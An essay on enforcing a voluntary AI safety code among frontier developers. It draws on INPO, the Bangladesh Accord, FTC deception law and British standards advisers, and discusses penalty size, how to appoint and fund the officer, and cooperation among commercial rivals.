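About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant. The team watches operators work, interviews them and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The utility and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can see the results, but the public cannot. A campaign group sued to obtain INPO reports that the commission held, but lost in 1992. The appeals court reasoned that the government may withhold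 commercial information that a company volunteers and would not normally make public.

Supporters of this secrecy argue that engineers will admit mistakes to colleagues from other plants, and inspectors can write bluntly, if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO also used the ratings to apply pressure. At an annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives how every utility had scored, so those with the lowest scores had to face the people whose businesses their plants put at risk.

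The utilities also face financial pressure. They insure their plants through a company they jointly own, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant.

INPO's toughest known intervention worked, but it came only after the regulator had acted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. By Rees's account, INPO had been criticising the plant for years without much success. Early in 1988 INPO's president told the utility's board that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's two top executives soon left.

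Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during INPO's first two decades. The regulator also tightened its supervision in that period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused. Secrecy also makes INPO's failures hard to study. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, after years in which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage.

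Only some of INPO's conditions hold for AI. Developers share some risk, because a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all of them. Their chief executives also know each other, and six of them, or their close colleagues, have signed the same document at the White House. But most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO and lost little by showing an engineer from another state how they ran a plant, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. The chief executives might also welcome a rival's bad score, which could reach the press within hours.

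AI inspectors also have no agreed standard of good practice to compare a company with. Cotra calls the science of assessing whether humans could lose control of AI "nascent" and says that most safety claims by companies are too imprecise to verify. Developers do not appear to insure one another through a common fund, and no American regulator can close a frontier developer the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant.

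The officer could still borrow part of INPO's method by giving each company's board a confidential comparison with its rivals on matters such as security. That would encourage improvement between cases, but it would be a poor substitute for public findings because most of the people with reason to act on a bad rating could not see it.

### A ladder of penalties

A code needs penalties that start small, because an officer whose only option is expulsion will probably never use it. The chemical industry's association, for example, never expelled a member in the first decade of Responsible Care.

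| Penalty | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The company runs the test it skipped or publishes the missing document | It may keep whatever it gained from the delay |
| Published finding | The officer names the company and explains the breach | Customers may not care |
| Audit at the company's expense | Outsiders check whether the same fault exists elsewhere | The cost is tiny for a large developer |
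| Suspension | The company loses the right to call itself a signatory in good standing | It may simply leave the code |
| Contractual damages | An arbitrator orders the company to pay | Courts may refuse to enforce a very large sum |
| Referral to a regulator | The officer sends the case to an agency with legal powers | The agency may do nothing |

The officer could impose the first three penalties without anyone else's approval if the signatories had agreed to them in advance. A minor first breach, such as publishing a model card a week late, should usually end with a correction and a line in the annual report. Hiding a failed safety test should bring a more severe penalty immediately.

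A suspended company should lose the benefits of membership, including the right to advertise it, but still have to keep records and cooperate with the investigation. If suspension released companies from the code, the worst offenders would have the fewest duties. Suspension should end when the company has fixed the fault, so that it has a reason to stay in the code.

An officer who finds evidence of a crime or an immediate danger should refer it straight to the authorities rather than wait for other measures to fail.

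### Enforcement by contract: the Bangladesh Accord

The best example of an enforceable private safety agreement comes from the garment industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and global trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories. Brands joined voluntarily, but the Accord was a contract that bound them once they signed.

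A chief safety inspector led the inspections. He could not work for any brand, union or factory, and he was appointed by a committee with equal numbers from brands and unions. Under the contract, the committee could not interfere with his work unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. He had two weeks after an inspection to report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands. The report was then published with a plan for repairs, normally within six weeks. If he saw a severe and immediate danger, he had to tell the workers' representatives and unions at once. An AI officer should have a similar power to warn those at risk before finishing a case.

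The factories had not signed the contract, so the brands had to pressure them to make repairs. A factory that refused received warnings, and if these failed, every signatory had to stop buying from it. More than a hundred factories lost the signatories' business this way. In return, the brands had to agree on prices or other help that made the repairs affordable.

If a brand broke its promises, a union could complain to the committee and then take the dispute to binding arbitration, whose awards national courts can enforce. The unions did this twice in 2016, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused two brands of failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and of not negotiating terms that let suppliers pay for the work. The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that both cases could go ahead, and both brands settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, including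 $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

Because the parties settled, the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the agreement, and the public never officially learned the brands' names. Arbitration made the brands pay, but it didn't produce the public finding that an AI code would need. A code should require the company's name and the result to be published even when the parties settle.

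Most factories missed their first deadlines, but they had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections after five years, and more than 90% by 2020. A rival scheme makes it harder to credit arbitration for these repairs. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to sign the Bangladesh Accord and set up an alliance that gave unions no comparable right to take brands to arbitration. It reported 93% of repairs complete when it closed in 2018, in a smaller group of factories. Like the Bangladesh Accord, it inspected factories, published results and cut off those that refused to improve. Those shared features may have mattered more than the threat of arbitration in The Hague.

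An AI code could copy the contract, but it would need someone with the right and the desire to bring a case. The unions represented the people who would die in a collapse. Nobody has a comparable position in AI, where almost anyone could be a victim. The simplest solution is for each developer to sign a contract with the officer's organisation, which could take the developer to arbitration if it broke the contract. This could work across borders, since more than 170 countries have joined the treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards.

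Large customers could do what the clothing brands did and agree to buy only from developers in good standing. This would be harder for them, because a clothing brand could choose among thousands of factories, while a bank that has built its software around one of a handful of leading models cannot replace it in a week.

The size of any payment may also be a problem. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum in a contract that punishes a breach rather than estimating the loss it causes, and the loss from a skipped test that did no harm is hard to estimate. Since 2015, English courts have been able to enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it, so the choice of law in the code could matter a great deal.

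### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a broken promise even if no contract exists. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The commission has for years enforced this ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2023 Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, said that the same power covers deceptive claims companies make about AI, according to IAPP.

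The commission would have a plausible case if a developer's website promised outside testing before every major release, a hospital bought the model partly for that reason, and the developer had skipped the tests. The case would be weaker if the developer had made the promise only in a letter to the White House that no customer read. Vague wording is another obstacle, since it is hard to prove that a company misled anyone by saying it "will aim" to do something. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled in a shareholders' lawsuit against Hewlett-Packard that the company's code of ethics was mostly aspirational and did not promise that executives would obey it.

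The commission's penalties are also weaker than they look. For a first deception, it usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, with no fine. In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the commission to recover money for consumers through the courts. A company that violates an existing order can face much heavier penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

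States have their own laws on deceptive practices. California's top court ruled in 2002 that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so Nike could be sued over them for false advertising. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. California has already sued a frontier developer, OpenAI. When it filed the suit in November 2026, its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

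A code could make such cases easier by requiring each signatory to state on its product pages that it follows the code and accepts the officer's findings. Customers could then rely on the statement, and the officer's finding would provide an independent account of the facts. But company lawyers may respond by weakening the commitments before anyone signs.

Advertisers already use a private body that can refer cases to the commission. The National Advertising Division, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, decides whether national advertisements are truthful. Competitors bring many of its cases, and it can also open its own. After hearing from the advertiser, it publishes a decision, and the advertiser states whether it will comply. An advertiser that loses can appeal to a review board. If an advertiser refuses to take part or follow the decision, the division can refer the case to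 the commission and announce the referral.

The division reports that well over 90% of advertisers comply. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that a set of AI features was "available now", because some of the features were not available. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to follow it.

The threat of referral probably encourages compliance, though the commission does not have to act and seldom sues after a referral. Changing an advertisement is also cheap, whereas delaying a model could cost a developer months of sales. An AI officer should adopt the procedure but should not expect the same rate of compliance. The referral should contain the finding and evidence from the investigation but leave out anything the company said when asking for confidential advice.

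### How large does a penalty have to be?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out a simple way to think about punishment. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. To deter it, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be greater than the gain:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain*

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $200 million by skipping a month of promised tests, and has a 30% chance of getting caught. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $200 million divided by 0.3, or about $667 million. A $500 million penalty would have an expected cost of only $150 million, so the breach would still be profitable. If only half of detected breaches led to a penalty, the required penalty would double to about $1.33 billion.

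These numbers are invented, and real managers also care about the law, their reputations and the danger to other people. But the example still shows how far most private penalties fall short. The $2.3 million settlement in Bangladesh is about a third of one percent of $667 million, and even a thorough audit would cost a small fraction of the $667 million.

The loss from a damaged reputation could be larger. For a company worth $1 trillion, $667 million is less than 0.07% of its market value, and share prices often move by more than that in an hour. A drop in sales of about $1.33 billion could also reach the target, if half of each dollar of sales is profit.

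Whether a finding would cause such losses depends on who suffers from the breach. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated that when American regulators accused companies of misreporting their finances, the damage to the companies' reputations was 7.5 times as large as all their legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that share prices fell by only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. Investors punish a company that lies to them because they may stop trusting its accounts, but investors and customers have less reason to abandon a company whose pollution harms strangers.

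AI codes contain promises of both kinds. A business that sends its secrets to a model would care if the developer had lied about its security. It might care much less if the developer had skipped a test of whether the model could help with biological weapons, especially if the model was excellent and rivals had skipped the test too. The bad publicity over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently didn't drive large numbers of customers away. The officer also can't control the size of a reputational penalty. A small breach that is easy to report may damage a developer's reputation far more than a serious one that is hard to explain.

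An officer has more influence over the other parts of the calculation. Spot checks, protected employees and good records could raise the chance of detection from 30% to 60%, which would halve the necessary penalty to about $333 million. The code could also require a company to withdraw a model until it has finished the missing tests and to give up the profits from the early release. If detection always cost the developer its $200 million gain, the extra penalty would only need to exceed about $467 million at a 30% chance of detection, and about $133 million at 60%.

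## Who should appoint, pay and remove the officer?

If an officer's finding costs a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer has a strong reason to influence whoever writes the next one. Bribery would be risky, and it would be easier to help choose a lenient officer, cut the officer's budget after an unwelcome report, or hint at a well-paid job later.

### The British adviser on ministers' conduct

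In Britain, the prime minister appoints the official who investigates claims that the prime minister's own ministers have broken the ministerial code. Tony Blair created the post, now called the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, in 2006. The adviser also helps ministers avoid conflicts of interest. If OpenAI's chief executive appointed the officer who investigated OpenAI's managers, that officer would be in much the same position.

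In 2020 the adviser, Sir Alex Allan, investigated the home secretary, Priti Patel, and concluded that she had broken the code by bullying civil servants, though perhaps unintentionally. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, rejected the finding and kept her in office. Allan resigned over the disagreement, according to the Institute for Government's *Independent adviser on ministerial standards*.

Johnson left the post empty for about five months before he appointed Lord Geidt, a former private secretary to the Queen. Geidt investigated who paid to redecorate the prime minister's flat, but in late 2021 it emerged that he had done so without seeing some of Johnson's messages. Parties in Downing Street during the pandemic lockdowns caused months of further strain. Geidt resigned in June 2022, after a dispute with Johnson about international law and trade policy. The post stayed empty for six months,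 until Rishi Sunak appointed Sir Laurie Magnus.

An appointer can weaken an office by leaving it vacant, so a code for AI developers should name a deputy who takes over automatically, with full powers, whenever the officer leaves.

Less than three weeks before Geidt resigned, the UK government's *Statement of government policy* (2022) defended arrangements under which the adviser could open an investigation only with the prime minister's consent. The government argued that the prime minister answers to Parliament and voters for ministers' conduct, that unelected officials should be wary of removing elected ones, and that opponents might file complaints for partisan reasons.

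The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *The government should go beyond a low level of ambition* (2022) objected that the prime minister's adviser on ministerial conduct, unlike Parliament's standards commissioners, could not start investigations. The prime minister also still decided whether a minister had broken the code. The committee traced this weakness partly to the expectation that ministers should resign over any breach. A prime minister who accepted a more independent adviser might have had to lose a minister over a minor breach. AI companies may similarly find an independent officer easier to accept if minor breaches carry small penalties.

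The government's democratic argument hardly applies to AI developers, because voters cannot remove the chief executive of Anthropic as they can a prime minister who protects a bully. Shareholders may be able to remove the chief executive, but they may also have profited from a breach of the code.

Keir Starmer strengthened the role of the UK's ministerial standards adviser in November 2024. The adviser now only has to notify the prime minister in writing before opening an investigation, and can require the publication of the resulting advice, according to the *Terms of reference for the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards*. The prime minister still decides whether the minister stays. In September 2025 the deputy prime minister, Angela Rayner, resigned after the adviser, Laurie Magnus, found that she had broken the ministerial code over the tax she paid on a flat. So an adviser whom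 the prime minister chose can still help to force out a senior minister, at least when ignoring the finding would be politically damaging.

But the improvement may not last. Magnus notes in the UK government's *Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards annual report 2024-2025* that each new prime minister customarily issues a new version of the code. The terms of reference also do not limit the prime minister's freedom to dismiss the adviser. In 2023 Rayner herself proposed moving the adviser's work into a commission with a legal basis. The government set up a commission but gave it no legal basis and left the adviser outside it, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to establish a new independent ethics commission?* (2026).

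### Four possible appointers

An AI code could leave the choice of officer to the signatories, to a board on which independent directors outnumber them, to a government, or to a panel drawn from several groups. The table gives plausible terms for each.

| Appointer | Who can block a candidate | Term | Who can dismiss the officer, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Any company, if all must agree | Three years, renewable | A majority of the companies, for any reason |
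| Board with an independent majority | The independent directors, voting together | Five years, renewable once | The board, for misconduct or poor performance |
| Government | A minister or president, and the legislature if it has to confirm the choice | Open-ended, unless a law fixes a term | The minister or president, for any reason unless a law limits them |
| Mixed panel | Any one group, if all its members object | Six years, not renewable | Two-thirds of the panel, for proven misconduct, incapacity or a hidden conflict of interest |

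The companies could choose the officer jointly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI chose the first executive director of their industry group this way in 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. That suits an industry group, whose director works for its members, but an officer has to judge them. If every company must agree, each can veto any candidate it considers strict, and the job may go to whoever worries them least. If a majority is enough, a small developer's largest rivals may choose the officer who judges it. Joint selection is quick, though, and companies may share secrets more readily with someone they chose.

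A board with an independent majority would stop the companies from controlling the choice of officer outright. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a seat for each company, plus independent directors approved by a government agency. If the six signatories of the White House Accord each had a seat, the board would need at least seven independent directors to outvote them. FINRA's board also has an independent majority, as Lawfare points out. However, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities.

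A government can choose someone with no obligations to the industry, but political appointments can be insecure. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, according to a report relayed in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. But in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department said that Burns was still being onboarded when it decided to go in a different direction.

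His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent agency then took over as acting director. An officer on similar terms could lose the job for criticising a company the president liked, or for having worked at one the president disliked.

A law can make a public appointment much safer. Northern Ireland's Commissioner for Standards, who investigates members of its Assembly, serves a single five-year term, which only an Assembly resolution can end early, according to Ungovr's *Commissioner for Standards for the Northern Ireland Assembly*. But no government is an obvious choice to appoint an AI officer. The Seoul commitments have signatories in the United States, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and few of them would happily accept an official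 whom another country's president could replace.

Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission, which oversees standards in public life, has both independent and political members. The chair and six other members are independent, and the leaders of the three largest parties in the House of Commons nominate the political members. The prime minister appoints the independent members to single five-year terms after an open competition, according to the commission's *EIC Terms of Reference* (2025). Because the commission does not investigate individual cases, it is a better model for a panel that chooses an officer than for the office itself.

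For AI, such a panel could have three members from the signatories, three from governments and three from universities and public-interest groups. A candidate would need six votes, including at least one from each group. No single company could then block a candidate, though all three industry members together could. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations on any new American standards body, partly because other countries may not trust one that American companies fund. A mixed panel would be slow, and its members might trade votes and settle on candidates who offend nobody. If the panel could not agree within 60 days, a retired judge could pick from its shortlist.

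The panel is probably the best of the four, mainly because the people who lose from a strict finding would be a minority of those choosing the officer. A single six-year term would improve it further, since an officer hoping for reappointment has reason to go easy on the companies in the final year, even if nobody asks for a favour. The officer's technical knowledge would soon be out of date, but the office can hire younger specialists more easily than it can restore a reputation for independence.

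Allowing dismissal for "poor performance" is risky because a company that has just lost a case will often think the officer performed poorly. The code should state that disagreement with a finding is never a ground for dismissal, and an outside judge should confirm the facts before the panel votes.

### Who might lead the Standards Authority?

The candidates considered for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI give an idea of who might be available for such jobs. Asianet Newsable relays a report that the authority's working group considered two people for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were reportedly on a shortlist for chair. The possible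 scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The companies do not appear to have appointed any of them.

Former officials such as Krishnan and Prabhakar know how governments work, but they may have to judge decisions that their own colleagues encouraged. Krishnan was planning to leave the White House at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and he was mentioned as a candidate for the authority less than three months later. Prabhakar served in the White House that obtained the 2023 voluntary commitments, so she might find it awkward to call them badly drafted. Each might also look partisan to the other party.

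An investor such as Friedberg understands how companies raise and spend money but may own shares in a developer, its suppliers or its customers. A stake in a small start-up could matter as much as one in OpenAI if the start-up's product depends on an OpenAI model. Rice co-founded a consultancy that advises companies, so the signatories' rivals would want to know who its clients are.

The scientists probably understand the evidence best, but they also have the closest ties to the companies. METR has teams working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the authority plans to set qualifications for independent auditors. Barnes could therefore be advising on rules that decide whether her own organisation gets work. Christiano's conflict is more direct, because OpenAI's foundation controls the company. He would have to leave its board or stay out of everything that affected OpenAI or its competitors,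 which would leave him little to advise on.

This suggests that very few people have both deep expertise and no ties to the industry, so a code needs rules for managing conflicts of interest as well as avoiding them. It is not evidence that any of the six would act improperly.

### Shares, past employers and later jobs

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, offers a starting point. He proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set standards for AI developers and audit them. These bodies would need some staff from the industry, and he suggests four ways to keep them independent:

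- Staff could have to sell their shares in frontier developers.
- People who had recently worked for a developer could not sit on the boards.
- A law could cap the proportion of staff with industry experience.
- The commission's routine audits could check for conflicts of interest.

Ball leaves the details open, including how recent is "recent" and how high the cap should be.

Selling shares removes the most obvious temptation. An investigator who kept $5 million of stock from an old job at a developer would lose $500,000 if she published a harsh finding that cut the share price by 10%. If she owned stock in a rival, she could gain from the same finding. The rule should cover shares in every signatory, their main competitors and suppliers such as Nvidia, including those held by a spouse. Broad index funds could be exempt, since almost every pension contains some Microsoft or Google. Shares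 in private companies can be hard to sell, so an investigator who still holds some should stay off any case that could affect their value.

A ban on recent employees is harder to design. Two years would probably be long enough for the officer and deputy, because projects and colleagues change quickly at AI companies. Applying the same ban to every investigator would exclude many of the people who know where a developer keeps its records. It makes more sense to bar investigators only from cases involving their former employers. Burns's removal is also a reason to set the rule before anyone names a candidate. Otherwise, an appointer can claim a conflict of interest whenever it wants to remove someone.

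According to the Scottish Government's *The Scottish Ministerial Code*, Scotland has three independent advisers on the code, and if one has a conflict of interest, another leads the work. An AI office could similarly appoint deputies with different backgrounds, so that a former Google engineer never has to lead an investigation of Google.

The public should be able to see these arrangements. Britain's Sovereign AI unit published details of how it hired a managing partner in 2026. *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) describes a competition among more than 60 candidates in which ministers took no part, and states that Ashman stays out of decisions that involve her personal or financial interests.

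The prospect of a later job with a developer can influence an officer before any offer is made. Several people who shaped British AI policy have since joined developers. Matt Clifford, who guided the preparations for Britain's 2023 AI summit and helped to shape what became its AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in September 2026, according to Free Times' *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs* (2026). Sunak, who was prime minister at the time of the summit, has also taken a job there. Neither move is evidence that anyone did Anthropic a favour while in government, but if an officer later joined the company, people would wonder about every case it had won.

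For two years after leaving office, former British ministers must ask the independent adviser about any new job and follow the advice. If they ignore it, the adviser can do little more than inform the prime minister. An AI officer's contract could remove the temptation to favour a future employer by banning work for any signatory for two years after the officer leaves and paying a salary in the meantime. If the officer earned $600,000 a year, this would cost only $1.2 million once every six years. Junior investigators could face a one-year ban covering only the companies they had investigated.

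### Six ways to pay for the office

Suppose the office costs $20 million a year: $14 million for forty staff at an average cost of $350,000, $4 million for computing and security, and $2 million for lawyers. These figures are invented but large enough to show how each method of funding would work.

Charging every company the same fee is the simplest option, and no company could claim special treatment for paying more. But a fee that Google would barely notice could keep a start-up from signing. The code could instead require each company it covers to pay in proportion to its revenue. Only revenue from AI should count, since Google earns most of its money from advertising. A company that puts AI into all its products would have a lot of freedom in deciding how much of its revenue comes from AI, so an outside accountant should check the figure.

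A levy on training spending would charge the most to companies that train the largest models. Training spending may reflect the danger better than sales do, but developers guard these figures closely and could argue for months over whether a failed experiment counts as training.

If the office relied on charges for each case, it would have a reason to open more cases and prolong them. If only companies found guilty paid, it would also have a reason to find them guilty. Charging the people who complain would discourage complaints. So even if it seems fair to charge companies for the trouble they cause, any charges for cases should go into a reserve that does not affect the office's budget or salaries.

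An endowment would give the officer the most freedom. To spend $20 million a year at a withdrawal rate of 4%, the office would need $500 million at the start. The AI safety research fund that the Frontier Model Forum's members announced in 2023 had a little over $10 million, enough to run this office for about six months. Companies may hesitate to give so much money to someone they can no longer influence. One legitimate concern is that an office with a permanent income could become slow or careless, and no one would be able to correct it.

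Public funding would make the officer independent of the companies but not of politicians, who could cut the officer's budget after a finding against a popular employer. It might also come with civil-service pay limits.

### What happens when the largest payer leaves?

The table divides the $20 million among five imaginary companies with combined AI revenue of $100 billion. The last two columns show what the other four must pay to keep the budget at $20 million if Company A leaves.

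| Company | AI revenue | Equal fee | Revenue levy | Equal fee without A | Revenue levy without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $4 million | $10 million | – | – |
| B | $25 billion | $4 million | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| C | $15 billion | $4 million | $3 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| D | $8 billion | $4 million | $1.6 million | $5 million | $3.2 million |
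| E | $2 billion | $4 million | $0.4 million | $5 million | $0.8 million |

Under equal fees, Company E pays 0.2% of its revenue, 25 times the proportion that Company A pays. Under the revenue levy, every company pays 0.02% of its revenue, but the office depends on Company A for half its income. If Company A left, the office would lose $10 million, and the other companies' fees would have to double to replace it. Company A would save only about two hours' revenue. This imbalance makes a threat to leave powerful even if Company A never makes it openly.

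Capping each company's share at 30% of the budget would reduce the problem. A and B would each pay $6 million, C $4.8 million, D $2.56 million and E $0.64 million. Company A's departure would cost the office $6 million instead of $10 million, and E would still pay far less than under equal fees.

Long commitments and payment in advance would help more. Each signatory could commit to five years of fees and always keep the next two years' worth in an account that only the office can draw on. Under the uncapped levy, Company A would have $20 million there. If it resigned during an investigation, the office could keep spending the company's deposit for two years while the panel adjusted the other fees or found other funding. The contract should also make a departing company keep paying until any open case against it ends.

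The signatories should not vote on the budget every year, because they could cut it after an unwelcome finding. The appointing panel could fix the budget for five years, with increases for inflation and an agreed sum for each investigation beyond the expected number. Annual accounts and an outside audit would reassure the signatories that the office was not wasting their money.

### Should AI companies pay at all?

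The dispute over industry money became urgent in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, with a board of independent technical experts under federal oversight. He wanted the industry to fund it so that it could afford talent and computing power, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the plan.

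Nguyen and colleagues responded on 23 July by proposing to separate three jobs and fund them differently. The people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would take no money from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops common benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Their example pairs RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

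They also want companies to promise money and access to their models together, for several years at a time, so that neither can "be quietly withdrawn". The access would cover models that a company uses only internally. Otherwise, a developer could pay its fees on time while refusing to let anyone examine its most dangerous system.

Their main evidence is the record of credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The comparison fits the White House Accord well, since each signatory is to hire its own external auditor by 31 December 2026. It fits a code with a single officer less well, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire another agency, whereas signatories could not switch officers.

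Ball's framework would bring back some of this choice, because several licensed bodies would compete for developers. He tries to prevent a race to the bottom by making every developer under a lax body lose its protection from certain lawsuits if the commission revokes that body's licence. Developers would then have a reason to avoid an overseer that their reckless rivals liked. A voluntary code offers no such protection that could be withdrawn, which is a good reason for it to have only one officer.

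Supporters of industry funding reply that nobody else can pay for the necessary experts. Mark argues that industry funding would let an oversight body pay market wages without government salary limits. Ganz and Koch reported median pay of about $557,000 for engineers at Anthropic. At that rate, 20 specialists would cost more than $11 million a year, while most US civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 each. Nguyen and colleagues accept that talent is the scarcest resource and that most of it works for private companies. They suggest borrowing company engineers to build the shared tools and training independent evaluators through scholarships that require a period of service. It would take years for those scholarships to produce anyone able to investigate a frontier developer.

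But the salary argument is about who employs the experts. A private nonprofit can pay market wages with money from any source, and METR has paid its researchers mainly from donations. Finding enough money from neutral sources is harder. Nguyen and colleagues do not identify any, and some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies.

The officer's work also does not divide neatly into three jobs. Deciding whether another month of training makes a model "new" is partly standard-setting, even when the decision is given as advice to one company. As a reasonable compromise, foundations or several governments could pay the people who write the code and publish general guidance on it, which might cost $2 million or $3 million a year. A capped levy on the companies, paid two years in advance, could cover investigations and private advice. The companies would still provide most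 of the money, but they could not withhold it from an officer who had ruled against them.

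## How can one officer enforce a code among commercial rivals?

Even an officer who is well funded and hard to remove has to get competitors to hold back at the same time. No developer wants to spend a month on tests while a rival skips them and takes its customers. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this problem in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people do.

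Suppose companies A and B have signed a code that requires a month of outside testing before each launch. The numbers below are invented. Each combines sales, costs and public trust, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | B keeps the code | B breaks the code |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the code | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A breaks the code | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

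If B keeps the code, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the code, A gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. So A gains 1 by breaking the code whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both break the code and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

An officer can reverse this with an expected penalty (its size times the chance of detection) above 1. At 1.5, a company that breaks the code alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, and if both break it, each gets 0.5 instead of 2. Each company now does better by keeping the code, whether or not its rival does. A company that would like to test its models properly therefore has a selfish reason to want an officer, who can stop its rival from gaining an advantage by breaking the code.

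Now suppose B never signed. The officer cannot penalise B, so B skips the tests. A gets 1 if it keeps the code and 0.5 if it breaks the code and is penalised. If A had not signed either, it could have skipped the tests and got 2. Signing therefore leaves A worse off by 1, and a company that expects this may refuse to sign.

People inside AI companies describe the same pressure. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he slacked off, other companies' models would advance anyway. He added, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

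### Repeated launches, mistakes and more companies

The table covers a single launch, but developers face the same choice with every model. Suppose each company keeps the code until the other breaks it, and then stops for good. A company that breaks the code gains 1 now and loses 1 at every later launch, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values each launch at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, or *d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain of 1 when *d* is above one half. Companies that care enough about the future can therefore keep a code without any penalty, if they can see each other's breaches. A developer that expects the next model to decide the whole race may not value later launches enough for this to work.

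The penalty for breaking the code must be larger if the officer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a company gains 1 by breaking the code, and the officer catches 60% of breaches but also wrongly finds against 10% of companies that kept it. With a penalty of 1.8, a company that breaks the code loses 1.08 on average, but one that keeps it still loses 0.18. Keeping the code therefore saves a company only 0.9, which is less than it would gain by breaking it. The penalty has to exceed 2 to deter breaches. A false finding could also set off retaliation between companies that had both kept the code.

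With six signatories, each company has to trust five others. If each of the five has a 90% chance of keeping the code, the chance that all of them do is 59%. Each company may also leave it to others to complain, since one rival's breach does only a little harm to each of the others.

### How British drug companies report each other

A penalty deters nobody if breaches go unnoticed, and competitors are well placed to notice them. British drug companies can report a rival to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which enforces the code of the industry's trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). The code mainly covers how companies promote medicines and deal with doctors.

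Anyone can complain to the PMCPA. It received 262 complaints in 2025, 70 of which had nothing to do with a drug company, and took 100 forward. People who described themselves as health professionals made 61 of those 100, and members of the public made 12. Companies reported themselves four times, and current or former employees made two complaints. Rival companies made only ten complaints, but nine went forward, compared with just over a third of the rest.

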